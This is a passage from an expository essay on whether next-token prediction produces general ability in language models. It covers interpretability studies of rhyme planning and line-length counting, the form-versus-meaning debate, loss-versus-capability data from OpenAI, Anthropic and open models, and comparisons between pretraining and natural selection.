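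They then tested this in Claude itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that ended in "habit" and had a different structure. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For a poem about moonlight, adding "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the same intervention had an effect only at the line break.

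The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features increased the probability of "like", which sets up a comparison that can end in "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case shows that such planning can happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

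Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so what was found in it can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, provide a better comparison. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all of them. For two rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the vectors at the end of lines with each sound, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position.

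In one couplet, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma 2 continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, the second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the intervention produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. It worked much worse in two of the base models, which were also poor at rhyming.

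To check whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the line again. All the models ended the line with the original rhyme sound more often than chance, even with nothing left in the context to rhyme with. Instruction-tuned models generally did better on these tests than base models, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Pretraining seems to produce some of this ability, and later training seems to strengthen it.

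It is less clear how much planning this involves. The network might simply store a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and retrieve it while generating the second. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that attended to the end of the first line. Changing only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the intervention's effect in four examples. This seems closer to looking up a target than to considering several complete lines. The evidence of planning is stronger for Claude, because its features stood for particular words.

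Rofin and colleagues doubt that looking ahead generally involves planning. In Gemma 2, the features that mainly affected later positions were less useful for predicting tokens a few places ahead than the features that helped with the next token. They think most such predictions succeed because neighbouring tokens depend on similar information. However, this result is an average over many kinds of text, and preparing for a distant token is unusually useful in poems.

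### Counting characters

Predicting where a line ends is a better example of something a network must learn from ordinary text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42, so the next token should be a line break.

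A person can see when a line is full, but a model receives only token numbers, which do not show how many characters each token contains. To predict a line break, the model has to learn each token's length, add up the lengths on the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the word it would otherwise predict.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of all these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. After the first layers, a linear probe recovered the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985.

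The average vectors for different counts form a twisted curve, mostly within six dimensions, rather than the straight line that the probe alone would suggest. Attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the line width, and several heads together estimate how much space is left on the line.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses these counts. Removing the dimensions that hold them greatly increased the loss on line breaks but barely changed it on other tokens. When the researchers replaced the vectors for one count with the average vectors for another, Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

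Claude's post-training matters less for line breaks than for poems, because even very small pretrained models can predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for separate skills in a model with 70 million weights by grouping similar gradients. Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups. The web pages and documents in a corpus contain no instruction to count characters, but counting helps a model predict where lines end.

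### Form and meaning

Some critics argue that nothing found inside a model could show that it has learned meaning from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only form, so they conclude that a model cannot learn this relation from text alone.

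They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. Two stranded people use the cable to send each other messages. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and has no way to connect the words with them.

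Bender and Koller give another example, in which a model trains on Java programs without any information about what happens when a computer runs them. They argue that it could learn to write plausible programs but not to work out their results.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues drew a practical warning from this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people naturally assume that fluent text comes from someone trying to communicate.

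The Othello experiment shows that a network can learn more than how to recombine familiar sequences. The network was trained only on sequences of moves, yet it built up a representation of the board. Changing that representation changed its predictions correctly, even for boards that no legal game could reach, where it had no familiar sequences to recombine. The line-break study gives a similar result for real text, where the model tracks the number of characters on a line even though that number does not appear anywhere in the tokens.

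Neither experiment connects a token with anything outside the data. If the same 60 tokens had described lamps that switch on and off by the rules of Othello, the network would have learned the same vectors. The researchers supplied the link to the game when they labelled the probes' training examples with black and white discs. By Bender and Koller's definition, the network therefore has structure but no meaning. Philosophers who think that an expression's meaning consists partly in its relations to other expressions would disagree, and a probe can't settle which definition is right.

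The orbit study supports a weaker version of the criticism. A model can predict observations very well without learning what causes them, especially if another description predicts them equally well. Othello may be a favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the board and the legal moves depend directly on the board. Text records the world much less completely, and writers leave out what they expect readers to know.

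The octopus example also counts less against models trained on the web, because the octopus hears only two people's conversations, while web text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and how to make weapons. A current assistant could easily give the advice. This shows that text can contain enough information to answer, but Bender and Koller could reply that the person on the island still has to connect the answer with actual sticks.

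They concede that a model could learn something about meaning from public code, which often contains tests that specify what a program should return for a given input. But they argue that the model's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. The findings on Othello and line breaks make that condition less convincing, since nobody equipped those networks to recognise a board or the width of a line. Many assistants have also been trained with reinforcement learning in which a computer runs the programs they write and scores the results. This gives them information about what programs do, so the argument from form alone applies most directly to base models.

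## Prediction and ability across generations of models

If next-token prediction produces general ability, models that predict better should usually be able to do more. Measurements across several generations of models allow a rough check of this. People are also a useful comparison, because they can do a great deal without being trained to predict tokens.

### People as predictors

Shannon measured how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In one experiment, a player guessed each character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 characters, the player got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

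An identical twin of the player could make the same guesses and recover the passage from the list of numbers alone, just as a receiver with the same model can decode a compressed text. From such counts, Shannon estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a player who can see the previous 100 letters. Guessing evenly among the 27 symbols would take 4.75 bits per letter. In Greene's tests on recent news, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needed 0.60 bits per byte, at the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is loose because the texts and alphabets differ.

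In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people guess the next token of web text and showed them the true token after each guess. The 60 participants were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 49% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat all but one of the participants. Practice did not seem to help much, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%.

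Loss depends on the probability given to the true token, not just on whether the first guess is right, so the team also estimated people's perplexity. Since nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word, participants saw two candidate tokens, one of them the true one, and said how likely each was to be correct. The estimate is rough, but people again did worse than GPT3-Ada, one of the smallest GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered.

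A model with 125 million weights can beat people at next-token prediction, yet most people are far better at following an argument, planning a journey or explaining a joke. General ability therefore clearly does not require skill at prediction, and beating people at prediction is not enough to give a small model their other abilities. The prediction score averages over every token, and many tokens depend on habits of wording that a model learns from billions of examples and a person has no reason to learn. Comparing systems that learned in the same way is a fairer test of the link between prediction and ability.

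### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power, as long as the other two are not limiting it. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an extrapolated estimate, in nats, of the entropy of their text. The fit implied that developers had been making models too large for their data. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and over four times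 the data. Chinchilla had the lower loss and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. The formulas predict a model's loss but not which tasks it will be able to do.

### OpenAI's loss series

Developers rarely publish the loss of their leading models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published it for the company's base models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. On text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model.

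The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.15 nats per token. Since e^0.15 is about 1.16, the newer model gives the true token 1.16 times as much probability, in the sense of a geometric average. That average rises from about 0.40 to 0.47, which looks modest. But over 100 tokens the advantage multiplies to e^15, or about 3 million. The newer base model finds a typical 100-token stretch of this code 3 million times more probable than GPT-4 did. (It doesn't follow that the model is 3 million times better at writing code.)

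The models' abilities grew a great deal over the same period. In OpenAI's 2023 results, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

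Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is fascinated by how well loss still correlates with how good the models seem in use, even though loss measures only prediction. The correlation appears in hindsight, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

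### The faster fall since early 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.15 nats would take almost seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second. The fit used only released models and left out an internal one with a still lower loss. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

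A straight line fits the earlier years rather poorly. The loss fell more than half as much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the 0.15 nats it has fallen since GPT-4, and then it almost stopped falling. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart.

The commenter gw suggests an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the line is steep after February because a backlog of research was released together, followed by larger training runs using computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw is not certain of this, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be shown to be better.

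The loss fell by 0.15 nats between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of about 0.04 nats a year. On gw's account, this average may be a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's two slopes.

### What the test text measures

All of these figures are for OpenAI's code. Code is full of brackets, indentation and repeated names that are easy to predict, so a loss on code can't be compared with a loss on web pages. A model could also improve a great deal on one and much less on the other. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this reason. It measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of text, whereas most earlier evaluations reported one figure for a mixed collection.

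The choice of code as the test text matters more if newer models trained on more code, since their loss would then fall partly because their training text had become more like the test text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing loss on a fixed text because the models in their experiment had different training data. Instead, they trained small models using combinations of model designs and public corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models. But if changes in data account for a good part of OpenAI's recent progress, results on a single fixed test partly reflect which kinds of text the company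 chose to add.

Another doubt concerns the tokeniser. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this change. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old vocabulary and 950 with the new one, and two models give the file the same probability, for a total loss of 910 nats. The loss per token would be 0.91 nats with the old vocabulary and about 0.96 with the new one.

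| Tokeniser | Tokens in the file | Total loss | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 910 nats | 0.910 |
| New | 950 | 910 nats | 0.958 |

The model with the new tokeniser looks worse, although it predicts the file equally well. Without a correction, the series would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The early years would look flatter than they were, and the acceleration would look larger. However, the change of tokeniser in 2024 could not by itself cause a fall in 2026.

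The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. Every model predicted the same text, so unusually hard or easy files would tend to shift all the losses together. The small size seems less of a problem for the gap between 0.91 and 0.76 than for conclusions about code in general or for small differences between neighbouring models.

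### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied in December with loss figures for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Pachocki proposes that companies use loss to help set common limits on development, and Kaplan objects that such limits would need other measures too.

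Kaplan compared loss with ability using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the values from the charts.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
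| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so Claude's loss of 0.279 does not mean that it predicts better than GPT-4o. The ability scores are more comparable, but Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings.

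From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss barely changes. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. The three Claude Sonnet models also differ by more than 10 points at the same loss.

The size of these gaps is less surprising given that the loss is measured on the base model and the ability score on the finished assistant, so reinforcement learning can change only the ability score. Two assistants built on the same base model would have identical losses however differently their developers trained them afterwards. Kaplan's comparison is therefore strong evidence that later training adds a great deal of measured ability, but it provides little evidence about whether a better base model makes that training more effective.

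GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a better pair for that question. Neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary, which fits this result, that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Even the lower bound can only be a tendency, since training could have made GPT-4o a much worse assistant than it was.

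### Trends that bend at different times

Loss and ability also changed at different times. The index of leading models' abilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places this speed-up at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the trend of either the Epoch index or METR's own.

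METR's researchers had expected a link between prediction and ability, because they think a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. In a note of 5 December 2026, three of them hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Ability tests usually let a model write out long reasoning before it answers, and a model that has learned to use 10,000 tokens of reasoning well can solve problems that an equally good predictor can't solve in 100. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and mainly from better prediction in others, while the index rose steadily.

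One result from the earlier acceleration is at least consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no speed-up in one, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Epoch AI also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and greater computing power at the time of use all arrived within a few months. Timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

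Looking at companies separately helps a little. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The simplest explanation, in nostalgebraist's view, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. This is harder to judge because better prediction and the jump in ability may have come fairly close together at Anthropic. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, stayed there until February 2025, and had reached 0.250 by April 2026. METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though less clearly than in OpenAI's.

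### Open models at a fixed perplexity

Public models allow a more direct estimate, because anyone can measure the loss of their base versions on the same text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, collected 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the base models on text written after all of them had been trained, corrected for their different tokenisers, and fitted

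ability index = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The term c is the yearly rise in the index among models whose base versions predict equally well. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.90.

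This quantifies Kaplan's objection, at least for open models. Roughly half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in prediction. The other half was associated with lower loss, even though every model in the sample had already been trained to reason. One would expect that share to be smaller if reinforcement learning had made the quality of the base model unimportant.

The result also bears on the worry about code, because Ivanov got similar estimates from three mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of other material. A model that predicted one mixture well usually predicted the others well too. But results on individual datasets did not always match so closely, and OpenAI's test consists of one company's code.

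Nineteen models is a small sample, and some came from the same developers. The release date stands in for everything other than the loss that improved over those 18 months, including post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, particularly if companies stopped improving pretraining and put all their effort into the later stages.

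### Correlation and cause

Between 2022 and 2026, developers used more computing power, better data and longer reinforcement learning, and both prediction and ability improved. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will be correlated, as OpenAI's number of employees and its models' test scores probably are. The correlation between prediction and ability therefore doesn't by itself show that one caused the other.

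Comparisons between models are more informative when they hold something fixed. Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same computing power, and neither had been through reinforcement learning, so Chinchilla, which had the lower loss, must have gained its advantage in pretraining. Between GPT-4o and o3, by contrast, later training raised ability with almost no change in loss.

Even in the first case, the lower loss may not have caused the higher score. Developers lower the loss by changing the data, the number of weights or the length of training, and these changes also affect the model's abilities. Adding more code to the corpus would lower the loss on OpenAI's test and make the model a better programmer, but it might not improve its history essays. The same drop in average loss can also come from different improvements. One model might lower its loss by 0.01 nats per token by predicting indentation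 better, and another by better predicting which variable a function is about to change. Only the second improvement would help much with finding a bug. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM with a slightly higher loss than a transformer was considerably better at learning from its context.

A capable model can also be deliberately made to score badly on prediction. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

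In a direct experiment, researchers would put several base models with different losses through the same reinforcement learning, then vary the reinforcement learning while keeping the base model fixed. Testing the models before and after reinforcement learning would show how much each stage contributed, and whether a better predictor gains more from the same later training. Researchers can't learn this from OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss series, because the companies changed both stages from one model to the next.

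## The comparison with evolution

Natural selection is the usual precedent for how a criterion as simple as the loss could lead to grammar or arithmetic. An animal either leaves offspring or doesn't, and nothing in that outcome describes how to build an eye. But animals with a patch of light-sensitive skin might escape a few more predators and leave slightly more young. If the patch forms a shallow cup in some of their descendants, those animals can also sense where the light comes from. Over many generations, small advantages like these led to eyes with lenses.

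The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the true token, not on how the model arrived at it. The linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, give an example from Dutch. Speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they do not shorten "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") to "ik weet wat das". Parents don't teach children this difference. A model that gave "das" a high probability in the second sentence would give too little to what people actually write, so training would adjust its weights to lower that probability. In an informal test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two cases and explained the difference in terms of sentence structure, though it could have learned the explanation from linguistics papers.

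In this sense, one could call pretraining evolution without hints. Useful structures build up in both cases although nobody describes them in advance.

| | Natural selection | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | The weights of one network |
| What the change depends on | How many offspring each organism leaves | How probable the model made the true token |
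| What nobody supplies | A description of how to survive | A description of how to predict |
| Example of a result | An eye | A circuit that keeps track of grammar |

Organisms have many traits that are leftovers or side effects, and networks can also have parts that aren't useful. In the Othello experiments of Rofin and colleagues, the network computed some features at positions where they didn't help, because it used the same weights at positions where they did.

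### Which loop pretraining belongs to

Human abilities come from both evolution and learning during life, so the comparison depends on which of these is compared with pretraining. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes them as nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning as the inner one. The genome is too small to hold a vocabulary or the face of someone's mother, so people mostly inherit ways to learn. Alexander thinks the most powerful part of the inner loop is predictive coding. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. For language models, the companies that design them correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's sensory prediction.

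Alexander uses this comparison to answer people who call a model "just a next-token predictor". Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a network that training shaped for prediction can contain any mechanism that predicts well, such as the curved representation of line length that Gurnee and colleagues found. Alexander admits that this simple version is slightly off, because it compares the outer loop in people with the inner loop in models. His main point is that the criterion used to select a mechanism doesn't describe how the mechanism works. That point doesn't depend on how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains, which neuroscientists still debate.

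Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, instead gives pretraining the role of evolution in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). His example is a zebra foal, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It can't have learned this from scratch, so its brain must start with elaborate inherited settings. A new neural network's billions of weights are random, so it needs a useful starting point too. Nobody can rerun evolution, but the internet has a vast supply of documents to train on, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

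The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned this comparison in an interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He argued that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair objection, but answered that pretraining does both, since a model picks up facts and also develops circuits for things like in-context learning. He would like to keep the circuits and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects it makes models rely too heavily on what they remember. The objection also seems to simplify evolution a little too much, since a foal inherits knowledge of how to run and not only an ability to learn.

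In another of Patel's interviews, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more language than any person hears or reads. Amodei attributes part of this difference to the starting point, since a model begins with random weights and a brain begins with many regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

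Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro make the strongest version of the comparison, claiming that training is a form of evolution and should not be called learning. They use it to reject an argument against Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with a universal grammar. Some researchers reason that language models learn grammar without one, so children could too. If training corresponds to evolution, however, a trained model corresponds to a newborn child that already has its inheritance, and the argument fails. They add that a network doesn't start as a blank slate anyway, because its design favours some solutions.

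| Who | What pretraining corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Alexander | Learning during life, by predicting the senses |
| Karpathy | Evolution, in a cruder form |
| Amodei | Something between the two |
| Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | Evolution, and not learning |

These versions can't all be right about what pretraining corresponds to in biology, but in all of them a simple criterion can produce complicated mechanisms. They differ mainly because pretraining gives a model what living things get partly from genes and partly from experience.

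### Gradient steps and blind variation

Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, whereas backpropagation computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call each gradient step a small mutation, but this fits poorly with their own definition of evolution as blind variation and selection in populations over generations. There is also usually only one network, so there is no population to select from.

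The two processes are closer on average than in their details. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. Suppose half the animals in a population have legs 0.1 cm longer than average and half have legs 0.1 cm shorter. The longer-legged animals leave 1.02 offspring each and the others 0.98, and the young inherit their parent's leg length exactly. In the next generation 51% have the longer legs, so the average rises by

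0.51 × 0.1 − 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.002 cm

Multiplying the variance of the trait (0.01) by the slope of fitness (0.2 offspring per centimetre) gives the same answer. The average trait value moves toward higher fitness, as in gradient descent with the sign reversed, though the mutations themselves were not directed that way.

When a model has many weights, computing the gradient is far more efficient than trying random changes. In a space with d dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and the square root of that is about 418,000. A small random change to all its weights would therefore typically affect the loss about 418,000 times less than a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it would increase the loss. Engineers sometimes train networks by random variation and selection, but they need many trials to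 get the information that backpropagation calculates directly.

This efficiency also undermines one of van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's comparisons. They treat each update of the weights as a generation, and write that models go through more generations than have occurred in the history of life. Given its batch size, GPT-3's training took roughly 100,000 updates. Life has gone through far more generations than that, since it has existed for more than three billion years and many microbes reproduce within hours. Their other measure of time is more reasonable. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text without stopping. They got this figure from ChatGPT, and it matches 300 billion words at 200 words a minute.

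Evolution and training share a weakness in that both depend on useful intermediate stages. A light-sensitive patch helps an animal before any lens evolves. Training on star graphs stalled because partial progress brought no gain, and the easier puzzles that Frydenlund added provided the missing intermediate stages.

### Bits per offspring and bits per token

If selection depends only on whether an organism reproduces, each organism provides the answer to one yes-or-no question. Such an answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and less when one outcome is more common. If one in four of the young survive to breed, the figure is

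−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

The number of offspring can carry more than one bit of information, but much of the variation comes from luck, such as a storm or a passing hawk. These bits also don't add up across a population, because many of them reflect the same advantage or accident.

Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a mathematical blog post, treats selection as a message from the environment to the population, with chance as the noise. The most that a population can gain in one generation is

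½ ln(1 + SNR) nats

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, which depends on the effective size of the population. A ratio of 3 gives a limit of 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. The post also gives the total cost of spreading a new gene variant to everyone as −ln p₀, where p₀ is the variant's starting frequency. In a population of 10,000 people with two copies of each gene, a new mutation starts at a frequency of 1 in 20,000, so spreading it takes 9.9 nats, or about 14 bits. If this takes 1,000 generations, the average for that variant is 0.014 bits per generation.

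Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an overall estimate of a handful of bits per generation for human ancestors. The estimate appears in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Pretraining provides a signal at every token. An untrained network that treats all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens as equally likely gets 15.6 bits of information from learning which one came next. The figure falls as its predictions improve. Much of this information is unpredictable detail that no model could use again. In the Karpathy interview, Patel compares the size of the trained network with the amount of text it was trained on. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token.

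Pretraining's 0.07 bits per token is small compared with evolution's limit of about one bit per offspring. The advantage of pretraining comes mainly from the number of tokens. The model processes fifteen trillion of them within months, while human generations take decades, and the gradient from each batch updates all the weights at once.

### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemicals, so it takes 2 bits to store, and Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base took a whole byte.) The weights of the Llama model take about 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much.

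The comparison with the brain is more lopsided. A common estimate is that an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. The genome has only about 0.00006 bits for each connection, so it can't list them and must instead encode rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience. A model's weights, by contrast, specify the whole network. This difference is the best support for Patel's remark that evolution mostly supplies an algorithm.

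A narrow limit may favour general solutions over long lists of special cases. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the lack of such a limit as one possible reason why language models from around 2024 seemed shallower than people. Karpathy similarly says that models can memorise a random sequence after seeing it once or twice, while people are bad at this and have to look for patterns instead. But later models have solved hard mathematical problems without such a limit, so any shallowness its absence causes can't be permanent.

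The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argued that brains and artificial networks resemble evolution because all three fit very many adjustable parts to very many examples, without first finding simple rules. The size of the genome is a problem for the claim that evolution shaped human brains in detail this way, but less of a problem for the claim that people learn this way during their lives.

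### Hints from people who already know

Eyes evolved without a finished eye to copy, whereas a language model trains on text by people who can already write grammatically, solve equations and translate from French. This text contains many worked examples of these skills.

The phrase "without hints" describes the loss accurately, but the training text does contain hints. Trainers don't explain how to solve an equation, but people who wrote worksheets did, and the loss rewards a model for predicting their explanations one token at a time. A closer biological parallel would be a species that evolved while surrounded by detailed records of how another species does everything it needs to do. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro recognise this difference when they describe the model's environment as the collective output of human intelligence. The difference weakens their comparison more than they allow,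 because human abilities had to exist before people could write the text.

This also affects what one can infer from the speed of training. Pretraining takes months, while evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to people who write, but pretraining starts with what those people wrote. The hints in that text don't have to concern the exact task. For example, talkie wrote a few short Python programs even though its training text was old, but it did have books of arithmetic and logic to learn from.

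In *The space of minds*, Karpathy adds that animals and language models face different demands from their environments. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, and failing at any one of these can kill it. A model that can't count the letters in a word only has a slightly higher loss on a few tokens. He thinks this is why language models' abilities are so uneven.

### Sutton's objection

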